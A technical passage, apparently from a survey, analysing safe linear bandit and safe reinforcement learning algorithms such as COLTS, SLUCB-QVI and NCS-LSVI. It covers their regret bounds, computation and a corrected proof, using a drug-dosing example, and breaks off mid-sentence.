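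In a simulation with ten directions in ten dimensions, ROFUL had clearly lower regret than Safe-PE, even though ROFUL's regret bound is weaker. Hutchinson and colleagues note that elimination algorithms often do worse in practice than optimistic ones, even when their bounds are better.

### COLTS and coupled noise

COLTS, Gangrade and Saligrama's method, combines the randomness of Safe-LTS with the optimistic targets of ROFUL. It targets the best action under perturbed estimates of rewards and costs. For this to work, the best safe action should often satisfy the perturbed limits and have a perturbed reward estimate at least as high as its true reward.

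If the perturbations are independent, they are unlikely to all be favourable when there are many limits. Suppose each is favourable with probability 0.16, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1. With one reward and nine limits, the probability that all ten are favourable is about one in 100 million.

COLTS therefore draws a single noise vector ζ, adds βΛ^(−1/2)ζ to the reward estimate and subtracts it from the estimate of every cost vector. For the best safe action, this raises the estimated reward by zw and lowers every estimated cost by zw, where w is again β times the action's uncertainty and z is the component of ζ in one direction. Before the noise is added, each estimate for this action is off by at most w, so if z is at least 1, the action satisfies all the perturbed limits and its perturbed reward is at least its true reward. The probability that z is at least 1 does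 not depend on the number of limits.

In the two-drug example, a draw with z = 1 for drug B changes the reward estimate from 0.3 to 0.8 and the cost estimate from 1.5 to 1. The doctor's target is then a half dose of B, the same as for ROFUL.

The proof requires coupled noise, but independent noise works better than the calculation suggests, because a target can be informative even if the best safe action violates one of the perturbed limits. In Gangrade and Saligrama's simple experiments, the rate of informative targets fell as the number of limits grew, but more slowly than the chance of favourable noise.

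### S-COLTS, E-COLTS and R-COLTS

The three variants of COLTS differ in what the agent knows in advance.

S-COLTS has a known safe action and enforces the limits strictly. Unless the safe action is the zero vector, the agent first repeats it until it has a reliable lower bound on the safety gap. After that, it computes a target in each round, moves as far from the safe action towards the target as it can certify, and plays the resulting action. It also returns to the safe action whenever its uncertainty about that action is too large. With high probability it never violates a limit, and its regret is of order

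(1 + (r*−r₀)/(τ−c₀))·√(d³T) + d²(r*−r₀)/(τ−c₀)²

where τ−c₀ is the smallest gap if there are several limits. The second term covers the rounds spent on the safe action.

E-COLTS has no known safe action but assumes that some action is strictly within all limits. It plays its targets without scaling them back, so its enforcement is soft. The perturbed limits may rule out every action, leaving the agent without a target. To make this rare, E-COLTS plays exploratory actions from a fixed list in of order √(d³t) of its first t rounds. The total violation is of order √(d³T). The main term of the regret is the same as for S-COLTS, except that the bound uses whichever strictly safe action makes it lowest, and the agent doesn't have to identify that action. This exploration is less focused than repeating a known safe action, so the additional term grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap instead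 of the inverse square.

R-COLTS requires only that some action meets the limits, even with no slack. In each round t, it draws noise on the order of log t times, solves the perturbed problem for each draw, and plays the solution with the highest perturbed reward. With high probability, at least one draw in every round is favourable, so the agent is almost always optimistic. Regret and total violation are both of order √(d³T) and do not depend on any gap.

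R-COLTS is also the easiest of the three to extend to patients in different conditions. S-COLTS requires a value for the gap between its safe action and the safety limit in each condition. If the safe action or its gap varies between conditions, the agent may have too little data to estimate the gap for a new one. Gangrade and Saligrama consider it unrealistic to assume that one action is safe for everyone, and they leave the general case open.

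### Computation in each round

Safe-LTS and LC-LUCB search for an action under one cone constraint per safety limit. Gangrade and Saligrama report that cone constraints often make this search ten times slower than linear constraints would. The search also gets harder during a run because a good algorithm collects most of its data near the best action, which makes Λ very large in some directions while it stays small in others.

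In S-COLTS, once the agent has drawn its noise, the perturbed limits are linear inequalities, so the agent can find its target by linear programming if the action set is a polyhedron. It needs the cone constraints only to decide how far to move towards the target, which is a search over a single number.

The saving in computation is greater for soft enforcement. DOSS has a better regret bound than R-COLTS by a factor of √d, but choosing its action is NP-hard. In d dimensions with m limits, the standard relaxation solves (2d)^(m+1) problems per round, which is about 3.6 trillion for nine dimensions and nine limits. R-COLTS solves about 100 linear programs in round 50,000 when it uses the number of draws its proof requires.

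In the table, ρ = 1 + (r*−r₀)/(τ−c₀), and the regret bounds omit constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with T. ROFUL, Safe-PE and Safe-LTS take the zero vector as the safe action.

| Algorithm | Enforcement | Regret | Choosing an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | Hard, without cost feedback | d√T with known positive slack, otherwise T^(2/3) | NP-hard in general |
| LC-LUCB | Hard | ρd√T, with 1 in place of r* | NP-hard in general, easy on finite star-convex sets |
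| OPLB | Hard, but only for the average cost of a policy | ρd√T, with 1 in place of r* | Can be intractable even on finite star-convex sets |
| ROFUL | Hard | d√T/τ | NP-hard in general, easy on finite star-convex sets |
| Safe-PE | Hard | √(dT)/τ² | Go through the list of directions |
| Safe-LTS | Hard | d^(3/2)√T/τ | One problem with cone constraints |
| S-COLTS | Hard | ρ√(d³T) | One problem with linear constraints |
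| E-COLTS | Soft | ρ√(d³T), for the most favourable strictly safe action | One problem with linear constraints |
| R-COLTS | Soft | √(d³T) | Order log t problems with linear constraints |

### Simulations

Simulations give conflicting results on whether randomness helps. Moradipari and colleagues report that Safe-LTS expands the certified set faster than optimistic algorithms, because random noise leads it to try more varied actions. Pacchiano and colleagues found that LC-LUCB had less regret than Safe-LTS in both of their experiments. One was the experiment with random segments in place of a ball. The other used ten segments in ten dimensions with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and learning was hardest at the lowest threshold, as expected from the scaling argument for a safe action with zero cost. Each curve averages only ten runs, and each group's algorithm did better in its own tests,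 so neither result is conclusive.

Gangrade and Saligrama compared S-COLTS with Safe-LTS on a problem with nine dimensions and nine limits, in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret and took 19 minutes in total, while Safe-LTS took 97. Neither algorithm violated a limit, although the permitted failure probability was 10%. This suggests that the confidence sets are wider than necessary, at least on this problem.

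Both algorithms used noise about a tenth as large as the theory requires, a vector of length 0.5 instead of √27 (about 5.2). The regret bounds do not cover noise this small, and Gangrade and Saligrama warn that it does not work for every problem. The safety guarantee still holds because it depends only on the certified set.

They also tested soft enforcement on the same problem, using R-COLTS with only one noise draw per round. After 50,000 rounds, the median regret was about 600, but the total violation was about 3,300, or 0.07 per round. The limit was 0.27, so the agent exceeded it by about a quarter on average despite its low regret. One or two more noise draws per round lowered the regret further and slightly increased the violations.

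### Quantum feedback

All these algorithms learn from one noisy sample per round, so their worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √T. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) shows that a learner can achieve much lower regret if it can run the process that generates rewards and costs as a reversible quantum circuit. Quantum mean estimation then reaches accuracy ε with about 1/ε runs of the circuit instead of 1/ε² samples.

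Their algorithm, QRS-COLTS, works in stages. In each stage it chooses one action by drawing coupled noise several times and scaling the best target back towards the safe action. It then plays this action for a number of runs inversely proportional to its uncertainty. The regret per run is at most proportional to the same uncertainty, so apart from slowly growing factors, every stage costs about the same. Only about d log T stages fit into T runs. For m limits the total regret is of order

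ρ√(m+1)·d²·(log T)^(3/2)

up to further logarithmic factors, and with high probability every action is safe.

Zhang and colleagues also study a model in which the learner tests superpositions of actions and the run ends if a measurement reveals an unsafe action. The regret again grows only with powers of log T, and the learner never has to estimate the cost vectors.

The speedup disappears if the learner receives ordinary measured outcomes, even if it processes them on a quantum computer. QRS-COLTS could therefore help tune a simulated quantum device, for example by choosing the readout pulse of a qubit, but not help choose doses for patients.

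## SLUCB-QVI: extending the method to many steps

When an episode has several steps, an action affects later rewards as well as the current one. An agent that takes a milder action to stay safe may therefore end up in a worse state and earn less for the rest of the episode. Amani and colleagues account for this in SLUCB-QVI (Safe Linear Upper Confidence Bound Q/V Iteration), which combines LSVI-UCB with the certified sets of the one-step case. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) cites both SLUCB-QVI and the 2025 method of Roknilamouki and colleagues as algorithms that use known safe actions to satisfy the limit with high probability.

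### The algorithm, line by line

Before the first episode, the agent sets every Gram matrix to its starting value and the value after the last step to zero. In each episode it then does the following:

1. It observes the initial state.
2. Going backwards from step H to step 1, it computes the certified set of every state with the projection formula, using all costs observed at that step in earlier episodes.
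3. In the same backward pass, it estimates action-values by regression as in LSVI-UCB, but the target for each earlier episode uses the highest Qₕ₊₁ among the *certified* actions in the state that followed. With the resulting weight vector wₕ, it sets

 Qₕ(s,a) = min{⟨φ(s,a), wₕ⟩ + κβ√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s,a)), H}

4. It plays the episode forwards. In each state it takes the certified action with the highest Qₕ, then records the reward, the noisy cost and the next state.

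LSVI-UCB takes both maxima over all actions and has κ = 1.

The restriction in step 3 matters as much as the one in step 4. Suppose a patient can develop a condition that only a full dose can treat. If the doctor's estimates assumed that a full dose would be available at the next visit, this condition would look valuable, and the doctor might choose treatments that lead to it. The estimates would stay too high no matter how many patients the clinic treated, because the doctor could never give the full dose.

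The agent can compute the certified sets without the backward pass. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* points out that when only actions can be unsafe, an agent can estimate the safe actions of each step separately. Every state has a safe action, so no choice at one step can leave the agent without a safe option at the next.

### How future value changes the bonus

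In a linear bandit, the scaling argument gave a bonus multiplier of 1 + 2(r*−r₀)/(τ−c₀), which makes up for the reward lost by stopping short of the best safe action. The same argument works with many steps if action-values replace rewards.

Suppose every new patient at the clinic is ill. An ill patient gives no reward, and a dose of x cures the patient by the next visit with probability x. A cured patient needs no further treatment and gives a reward of 1 at each remaining visit. As before, the expected severity of side effects equals the dose, the limit is 0.5, and a zero dose is the known safe action. The best safe policy gives a dose of 0.5 at each visit until the patient is cured.

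At the first visit, a half dose has a value of 2.125 and a zero dose has a value of 1.25. If the doctor can certify only a quarter dose, the value is about 1.69, which is 0.44 less than for the half dose. The immediate reward is zero for every dose, so a multiplier based on immediate rewards would be 1 and would not compensate for any of this loss.

The table gives the values for an ill patient and three possible multipliers. The first multiplier uses the true values, the second uses only the number of rewards still to come, and SLUCB-QVI uses the third.

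| Visit | Value of a zero dose | Value of a half dose | Multiplier from true values | Multiplier from remaining visits | SLUCB-QVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.125 | 4.5 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 17 |

The agent does not know the true values. It knows only that the reward of an episode is at most H, so shrinking an action can lose up to H. Amani and colleagues therefore set

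κ = 2H/(τ−c₀) + 1

For H = 3, τ = 0.5 and c₀ = 0, this is 6/0.5 + 1 = 13. For the same β, the bonus is 13 times as large as in LSVI-UCB. Only H−h+1 rewards remain at step h, so multipliers of 13, 9 and 5 for the three steps would be enough. The published algorithm uses H at every step.

A large multiplier slows learning because Qₕ is capped at H. With κ = 13, β = 2 and H = 3, the bonus alone exceeds 3 until the agent has the equivalent of about 75 observations in the direction of an action. Until then, the action's estimate stays at the cap unless its regression value is negative, and all capped actions have the same estimate. With κ = 1, the bonus is below the cap from the start.

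### The induction

The regret proof requires the estimated value Vₕ(s), the highest Qₕ over the certified set, to be at least V*ₕ(s) in every state and episode. Amani and colleagues prove this by induction from the last step to the first. Both values are zero after the last step. If the claim holds at step h+1, the regression at step h can underestimate an action's value only through statistical error, which is at most β times the action's uncertainty.

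Let a* be the best safe action in state s, let Q* be its true value, and let u be β times the uncertainty of its cost.

1. If the agent has certified a*, the bonus covers the possible error, so Qₕ(s,a*) is at least Q* and the claim is true at step h.
2. If not, consider the point a fraction α of the way from the safe action to a*, where α is the largest fraction that the agent can certify. Star-convexity guarantees that some action has these features.
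3. Action-values are linear in the features, so the true value of this action is αQ* plus 1−α times the value of the safe action. The second part is not negative, because rewards are never negative, and the proof drops it.
4. The bonus exceeds the possible error by κ−1 times β times the action's uncertainty. This surplus is at least (κ−1)αu, because projecting features and Gram matrix never increases the weighted norm.
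5. The estimate therefore reaches Q* if α(Q* + (κ−1)u) ≥ Q*. Since α is at least (τ−c₀)/(τ−c₀+2u), this is true whenever (κ−1)(τ−c₀) ≥ 2Q*. The chosen κ meets this condition because Q* is at most H.

As in the one-step case, u cancels, so the multiplier can stay the same as the agent learns. The third step drops the value of the safe action, which makes the result less precise. At the first visit in the example, the final condition requires a multiplier of 9.5, while the full expression requires only 4.5.

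The induction has to cover every state, including those the best policy never visits, because a milder action may lead to different states. The proof therefore assumes a known safe action and a star-convex set in every state.

### One confidence radius for two purposes

SLUCB-QVI uses the same radius β for the certified sets and the exploration bonus. Cost estimates need a radius of order √d, but value estimates need one of order dH because their targets depend on estimated values. The algorithm sets β to the larger of the two, so its certified sets can be much smaller than safety requires.

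In the one-step example with a single drug, the doctor could start with a dose of 0.25 when β = 2. If value estimates required β = 20, the projection formula would allow a starting dose of only 0.025. Ignoring noise, the doctor would have to treat more than 6,000 patients before the formula allowed a dose of 0.25.

Roknilamouki and colleagues use separate radii, β₁ for values and β₂ for costs. For a safe action with zero cost, their bonus is

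β₁√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) + (2H/τ)·β₂√((φ−φ₀)ᵀΛ_c⁻¹(φ−φ₀))

where Λ_c is the Gram matrix of the feature differences. The first term is the ordinary bonus of LSVI-UCB. The second compensates for the limit, and it uses the smaller radius and is zero for the safe action, which needs no compensation. SLUCB-QVI instead multiplies the whole bonus by κ, even for the safe action.

### The published regret theorem

The theorem that Amani and colleagues published in 2021 states that, with probability at least 1−2δ, the regret of SLUCB-QVI is at most

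2H√(T log(dT/δ)) + (1+κ)β√(2dHT log(1 + K/(dλ)))

where κ is the largest multiplier in any state and at any step. The first term comes from the randomness of the next states and the second from the bonuses. Up to logarithms, the total is of order κ√(d³H³T), which is κ times the bound for LSVI-UCB, and κ itself grows with H. The proof later needed correction, because it relies on a covering argument for a fixed set of actions.

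### RSLUCB-QVI

RSLUCB-QVI is the version that limits only the average cost of a randomised policy. It has the same two passes, but in each state the agent chooses a probability distribution over actions and draws an action from it.

The limit on the average applies separately to every state and step. A doctor may toss a coin to choose each patient's treatment, but cannot exceed the limit for severe cases by giving mild cases less. A budget for the whole episode would allow this. Separate limits also keep the Bellman equations valid, so the agent can still plan backwards. The maximum is now over permitted distributions instead of permitted actions.

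The estimated value of a distribution is the average of its actions' Qₕ, so the bonus is an average of uncertainties. This average is at least as large as the uncertainty of the average features that the agent uses for certification. For example, with λ = 1 and no data, a zero dose and a full dose each have an uncertainty of 1, so a coin toss between them has an average uncertainty of 1. Its average features are those of a half dose, whose uncertainty is only 0.71.

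The induction then works as before, with a mixture of the best policy and the safe action in place of the shrunken action. The multiplier κ is the same, but RSLUCB-QVI must apply the cap of H after averaging over actions, because capping each action first could push the average below the value that the induction requires.

The published theorem gives the same regret bound as for SLUCB-QVI, except that the second term is twice as large and the bound holds with probability at least 1−3δ. The additional δ covers the difference between the average uncertainty over a distribution of actions and the uncertainty of the action the agent draws. Regret is measured against the best randomised policy that meets the averaged limit. The proof uses the same covering argument.

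### The synthetic experiment

Amani and colleagues tested SLUCB-QVI on random environments with d = 5, H = 3 and τ = 0.5. They ran 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. The cost noise had a scale of 0.01.

The experiments compared SLUCB-QVI with two versions of LSVI-UCB. One was given the cost coefficients and, as expected, earned more reward than SLUCB-QVI. The other was not given them and maximised reward minus a penalty of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95 per unit of cost. Higher penalties led to fewer violations but less reward, while SLUCB-QVI had no violations.

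The comparison with penalties is less informative than it seems, because a fixed penalty on a linear cost cannot make the agent stop at a limit. Suppose a full dose adds 0.9 to the reward and has a cost of 1. The agent gives the full dose if the penalty weight is 0.85, because every increase in the dose is worthwhile, and nothing if the weight is 0.95, because no increase is. No weight makes a half dose the unique best choice, although it is the best safe dose.

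The environments were also made easier by low noise: 0.01 is tiny compared with a limit of 0.5, so a few observations are enough to estimate an action's cost almost exactly. Amani and colleagues drew the reward and cost coefficients from a standard normal distribution. Without rescaling, this gives many negative values, but the theory assumes that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. The induction uses this assumption to drop the value of the safe action.

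The simulation does not test the regret bound either. For these settings with λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and κ = 13, the cost estimates alone require β to be at least 2.3. At that value the bound is about 89,000, but no agent can lose more than 30,000 in 10,000 episodes of three steps if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Amani and colleagues treated β as a tuning parameter in their implementations. β also determines the certified sets, so a value below the one in the theorem would remove the safety guarantee, and the absence of violations would be only an empirical result.

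### Frozen Lake and CISR

The second experiment used RSLUCB-QVI on the Frozen Lake grid, where the cost of a move is the probability that it ends in a hazard. Amani and colleagues compared it with CISR (Turchetta and colleagues, 2020), a method in which a teacher intervenes to keep the agent away from danger. For CISR, they used the optimised interventions, which gave it its best results.

Each of 20 agents ran RSLUCB-QVI for ten episodes of up to 1,000 steps. An episode ended early if the agent reached the goal or a hazard. Success rates and returns were fairly comparable to those of CISR, but each CISR episode had 10,000 steps. Amani and colleagues conclude that RSLUCB-QVI learns faster.

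However, RSLUCB-QVI was given a safe move for each of the 100 squares in advance, while CISR relied on its teacher. RSLUCB-QVI also learned from a reward of 1 for moving towards the square nearest the goal and 0.01 for moving in any other direction. An agent that gets this reward at every move hardly has to plan ahead, so the experiment is a weak test of the many-step part of the algorithm.

The theory does not explain the good results after only ten episodes. With H = 1,000, τ = 0.1 and a safe action of zero cost, κ would be 20,001. The theory also allows the coefficients to differ at every step. An agent that learned them separately would start its tenth episode with at most nine observations per step to estimate 100 unknown coefficients. With the theorem's parameters, the bonus would almost entirely determine the agent's choices. The results must therefore come from tuning, from sharing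 data between steps or from the help described above.

The limit of 0.1 also does not prevent accidents over a whole episode. It allows a move alongside a hazard, which has a cost of 0.05 because the agent slips toward the hazard 5% of the time. If every move had a 10% chance of hitting a hazard, the most the limit allows, the agent would have an 88% chance of hitting one within 20 moves.

Wei and colleagues later used the same environment for LSVI-AE but did not compare it with RSLUCB-QVI. They used a separate feature for every combination of square and move, while Amani and colleagues used only 100 features, which encode where a move is likely to lead. This lets the agent apply what it learns about one move to others that lead to the same squares.

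### Computation

As written, SLUCB-QVI computes a certified set for every state, which is impossible if there are infinitely many. But the agent needs these sets only in the current state and in the states that followed its earlier actions, where it computes the regression targets. The number of these states still grows with every episode. The agent recomputes all the targets before each episode, so if no state ever repeated, a run of 10,000 three-step episodes would require about 100 million certified sets. If there are few states, the agent can instead compute one set per state and step.

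Each set requires its own projected regression, but the agent does not have to go through the data again. If P is the matrix that removes the direction of the safe action's features, the projected Gram matrix is PΛP. The agent can compute the projected estimate similarly from stored sums. The work per set then depends on d but not on the number of past episodes. The agent could probably reduce computation further by updating its estimates only when the determinant of a Gram matrix doubles, as LSVI-UCB++ does, although the published proof does not cover this change.

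Finding the best certified action can be intractable, as in the one-step case. The difficulty comes from the exploration bonus when the feature set is convex, although Amani and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the certified set.

Finite star-convex sets avoid the problem here too. In the synthetic experiment, each state has 100 segments, so the agent compares only the safe action and one cut-off point per segment, or 101 actions in total.

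The problem is easier for RSLUCB-QVI with finitely many actions. The estimated value of a distribution over actions is linear in its probabilities, and the safety condition is a cone constraint on them, so the problem is convex. Kitamura and colleagues simplify the one-step version further by certifying a policy as safe using the average uncertainty of its actions instead of the uncertainty of their average features. This is more cautious, but it makes the safety condition linear, so with finitely many actions the agent can find the best policy by linear programming.

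Kitamura and colleagues also classify Roknilamouki and colleagues' algorithm as computationally efficient, meaning that the computation it needs is polynomial in all problem parameters and does not depend on the number of states. This is clearly true if the agent only has to compare a short list of actions, as on a finite star-convex set, but less clear for the more general feature sets that the regret theorems allow.

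## An error in the first proof, its repair, and disconnected action sets

The 2021 proof of SLUCB-QVI's regret bound contains an error, so it does not establish that the agent learns as fast as Amani and colleagues stated. The error does not affect safety, because the agent certifies actions with a confidence ellipsoid for costs, which does not depend on its estimates of future reward. Roknilamouki and colleagues found the error and repaired the proof for star-convex action sets. They also showed that the repair fails when the available actions form separate pieces, and designed an algorithm for some of these cases.

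### Why one bound has to cover many functions

As in LSVI-UCB, the agent computes Vₕ₊₁ from the same episodes it uses in the regression at step h. The usual ellipsoid bound therefore does not cover the noise in the targets, which is Vₕ₊₁(s′) minus its expected value.

As an extreme case, suppose 100 patients receive the same dose and each develops a different condition out of a million equally likely ones. Let V be 1 for the 100 conditions that occurred and 0 for all others. The average of V in the data is 1, but its true expectation is 0.0001. The average is so far off because we chose V after seeing the data, and this would almost never happen with a function chosen in advance.

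An agent cannot overfit this badly if its value functions all come from a small enough class. If the class has N functions and we allow each one a failure probability of δ/N, the bounds hold for all of them at once with probability at least 1−δ. This adds only log N to the squared confidence radius, up to a constant factor, so N can be very large.

The class of value functions in LSVI-UCB is infinite, so the proof replaces it with a cover. This is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class differs from one of them by at most κ in every state. The covering number N_κ is the size of the smallest such set. After k episodes, the accumulated noise has a squared weighted norm of at most

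4H²[(d/2) log((k+λ)/λ) + log(N_κ/δ)] + 8k²κ²/λ

for every function in the class. The first part bounds the noise for the functions in the cover. The last term is the price of replacing the agent's actual value function with the nearest one in the cover. For κ = dH/k and λ = 1 it equals 8d²H², however long the run lasts.

Jin and colleagues build the cover by placing a grid of points in parameter space. At most (1+2R/ε)ⁿ points are needed to cover a ball of radius R in n dimensions to accuracy ε, so the logarithm of the number of points is roughly proportional to n. The value functions of LSVI-UCB have d + d² parameters.

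### Where the 2021 proof fails

A grid of parameters gives a cover of the estimated action-values Q, but the proof needs a cover of the state values V. Without a safety limit, the cover of Q also gives a cover of V, because V is the maximum of Q over a fixed set of actions. If two Q-functions differ by at most κ for every action, their maxima also differ by at most κ.

Amani and colleagues applied this result to SLUCB-QVI, where V is the maximum of Q over the certified set. That set also depends on the data, so two datasets can give the same Q but very different V.

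Suppose the drug comes in tablets with strengths of 0.25 and 0.4, the limit is 0.5, and the estimated value of dose x is 0.2 + 0.6x. If the worst-case severity per unit of dose is 1.24, the stronger tablet has a worst-case severity of 0.496, so the doctor certifies it and the patient's state has a value of 0.44. With slightly different cost data, the worst case might be 1.26 per unit and the tablet's severity 0.504. The doctor could then certify only the weaker tablet, and the value would fall to 0.35 even though the action-values are the same. The drop is just as large when the two worst cases are closer together, for example 1.2499 and 1.2501.

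The proof for RSLUCB-QVI, the version with randomised policies, uses the same step. The results for safe linear bandits do not have this problem, because a one-step problem has no future values to estimate.

### Separating the objective from the limit

The repair by Roknilamouki and colleagues treats the two sources of change separately. They call it Objective-Constraint Decomposition (OCD). To compare two value functions V₁ and V₂, they introduce an intermediate function V₃:

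| Function | Action-values | Certified set |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ | Q₁ | C₁ |
| V₃ | Q₁ | C₂ |
| V₂ | Q₂ | C₂ |

By the triangle inequality, |V₁−V₂| is at most |V₁−V₃| + |V₃−V₂|. The old argument bounds |V₃−V₂| because V₃ and V₂ share a certified set. V₁ and V₃ have the same action-values but different certified sets, so the proof uses star-convexity to bound |V₁−V₃|.

Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the two cost estimates, and let A₁ and A₂ be the matrices that describe their uncertainty, each equal to β₂² times an inverse Gram matrix. Define

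Δ = ‖γ₁−γ₂‖ + √‖A₁−A₂‖

where the matrix norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the known safe action has zero cost, the argument is as follows:

1. Changing from the first set of cost parameters to the second raises the worst-case cost of an action by at most Δ. (This is for actions whose features are at most 1 away from those of the safe action. The model allows distances of up to 2, for which 2Δ should replace Δ. The printed proof overlooks this, but it affects only constants.)
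2. The best action in C₁ has a worst-case cost of at most τ under the first parameters, so its worst-case cost under the second is at most τ + Δ.
3. Shrink this action towards the safe action, keeping a fraction α = τ/(τ+Δ) of the distance. The worst-case cost shrinks by the same factor and is now at most τ, so the new action belongs to C₂. Star-convexity guarantees that it is available.
4. The new action's estimated value is lower by at most (1−α)(H+u), where u is an upper bound on the ordinary exploration bonus. This is at most (Δ/τ)(H+u).

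A suitable α therefore exists in the interval [τ/(τ+Δ), 1]. The same argument with the two sets exchanged gives the bound in the other direction. The difference between V₁ and V₃ goes to zero as Δ does, so a fine enough grid of parameters again covers the state values.

In the clinic, suppose the doctor can give any dose instead of only two tablets. When the worst case rises from 1.24 to 1.26 per unit, the largest certified dose falls from 0.403 to 0.397 and the value falls from 0.442 to 0.438. Between 1.2499 and 1.2501, the value changes by only about 0.00004.

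### The cost of the repair

A stricter limit requires a finer grid. With Δ = 0.01, α is at least 0.98 if τ = 0.5, but is only guaranteed to be at least 0.83 if τ = 0.05. The finer grid adds the factor √log(1/τ) to the corrected regret bound.

The factor is less important than it looks. Taken literally, it would make the regret zero for τ = 1. In the theorem itself, 1/τ appears inside a logarithm together with other quantities:

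β₁ = c·dH·√log(dK/(τδ))

where β₁ is the confidence radius for values and c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

The larger change is that the cover now has to include the cost parameters, which raises the number of parameters from d + d² to 2(d + d²). For d = 5, H = 3, K = 10,000, τ = 0.5, β₁ = 60 and β₂ = 2.3, the published formula gives a log covering number of about 1,520, of which about 810 comes from the parameters added by the safety limit. Reducing τ to 0.05 adds about 130 more, which increases the confidence radius by about 4%. Doubling the number of parameters changes only the constant c, so it does not affect the order of the regret bound.

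Roknilamouki and colleagues describe their theorem as a refined version of the 2021 theorem, but it applies to a slightly different algorithm, which certifies actions with feature differences instead of the projection and has separate radii for costs and values. A similar scaling argument should work for the projection and for RSLUCB-QVI, where mixing a policy with the safe action would replace shrinking an action, but they do not prove either case.

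### An example with a gap

The third step of the argument fails if the shrunken action is not available. Roknilamouki and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example how badly this can affect the covering number.

The states are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to |S|. In each state, the agent can choose any a in [0, 1/3] or [2/3, 1], but nothing in between. The value of an action is Q(s,a) = a, and its cost is γ·s·a, where γ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The value of a state is therefore the largest available a with γ·s·a ≤ τ. The paper does not specify τ, but the numbers in its proof fit τ = 2/3. The values for four different parameters are:

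| γ | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

For γ = 1/j, the action 2/3 just meets the limit in state j. For any larger γ in the list, it violates the limit there, and the agent must choose an action of 1/3 or less. Any two of these value functions therefore differ by at least 1/3 in some state. If κ is less than 1/6, no function can be within κ of both, so the cover needs a separate function for each γ. There is one γ for each state, so the covering number is at least the number of states.

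Changing the parameter from 1/100 to 1/101, a difference of about 0.0001, changes the value function in state 101 by 1/3. If the agent could also choose actions between 1/3 and 2/3, the two values in that state would be 0.660 and 0.667.

The costs in this example grow with the state's number, which violates the bounds of the linear model, but the difficulty remains if we keep costs below 1. Let the states be distinct numbers s between 1/2 and 1, set τ = 1/3, and take the parameters γ = 1/(2s). For each of these parameters, the action 2/3 exactly meets the limit in the corresponding state and violates it in every state with a higher number, so no finite cover exists when there are infinitely many states.

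The example rules out this method of proof, but it does not show that low regret is impossible. All the value functions in the table fall or stay constant from left to right. For independent data, standard results bound the error uniformly over all such functions with values between 0 and 1, even though the class has no finite cover of the kind used here. An agent's data are not independent, so these results do not apply directly, but a different proof might still succeed.

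### The Local Point Assumption

A car that has to either wait at an intersection or accelerate hard to merge cannot approach hard acceleration in small steps. For such cases, Roknilamouki and colleagues replace star-convexity with the Local Point Assumption, which has two parts:

- **Near the safe action:** in every state, a small ball of available actions surrounds the safe action on the hyperplane, with a radius ε of less than τ/√d.
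- **Near the limit:** for any action with a cost between τ−ι and τ, the agent can also take the actions on the segment from it towards the safe action, up to the point where the cost has fallen to τ−ι.

For example, let τ = 0.5 and ι = 0.1. An action with a cost of 0.45 needs a segment that covers the first 11% of the way back to the safe action, where the cost reaches 0.4. An action with a cost of 0.3 needs no segment and can be isolated. Hard acceleration can therefore be separate from slow driving, as long as it either is well within the limit or has some milder variants.

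Neither assumption implies the other, because star-convexity does not require a ball around the safe action. The Local Point Assumption also conflicts with the paper's other assumptions that the safe action has zero cost and no action has a negative cost. Those two make the safe action a lowest-cost action, which a ball cannot surround unless all actions have the same cost. The assumptions are compatible if we measure costs relative to the safe action and allow negative costs.

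### How NCS-LSVI crosses the gap

The algorithm for this setting is called Non-Convex Safe Least Squares Value Iteration (NCS-LSVI). It has two phases:

1. For K′ episodes, the agent takes random actions whose features are exactly ε away from those of the safe action.
2. For the remaining episodes, it certifies actions with the difference method and takes the certified action with the highest optimistic value.

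The agent knows without any data that the actions in the first phase are safe, because they lie within the ball around the safe action.

Because costs are linear, the agent also learns about distant actions by trying random ones in all directions around the safe action. Similarly, a driver who has tried slightly different speeds and steering angles can estimate how the car will respond to hard acceleration without trying anything in between. At the end of the first phase, β₂ times the uncertainty is at most ι/4 for every action. An action's worst-case cost is then at most ι/2 above its true cost, so the agent certifies every action with a true cost of up to τ−ι/2, including those on the other side of a gap.

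The first phase also solves the problem with the covering number. An isolated action with a cost of at most τ−ι now has a worst-case cost of at most τ−ι/2, so a small change in the parameters cannot remove it from the certified set. Such a change may remove an action closer to the limit, but the second part of the Local Point Assumption guarantees a slightly milder replacement. The state values therefore no longer jump, and the OCD argument works again.

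Safe-LUCB, the earlier bandit algorithm, also starts with random exploration, but uses it to certify the best safe action. NCS-LSVI needs exploration mainly for the covering argument. Exploration also helps with optimism, because after the first phase the agent has either certified the best safe action or can take a slightly milder action on the segment next to it.

The preprint's proof works out only one direction of the comparison between certified sets and states that the other is similar. The other direction seems to need an extra step. Suppose an isolated action has a true cost just above τ. The agent's estimates exclude it, but slightly different parameters in the cover may include it. The assumption does not provide a milder replacement for an unsafe action, so the two value functions could be far apart.

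We can probably close this gap by building the cover only from parameters that certify no unsafe actions. Such a cover depends on the true cost vector, which the agent doesn't know, but the agent never has to compute the cover. It is used only in the proof, so it can depend on any quantity that is fixed in advance. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) relies on the same fact in a different problem, where the class of value functions to be covered contains a fixed but unknown matrix.

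### How long the first phase takes

The theorem requires the number of exploratory episodes K′ to be at least the larger of

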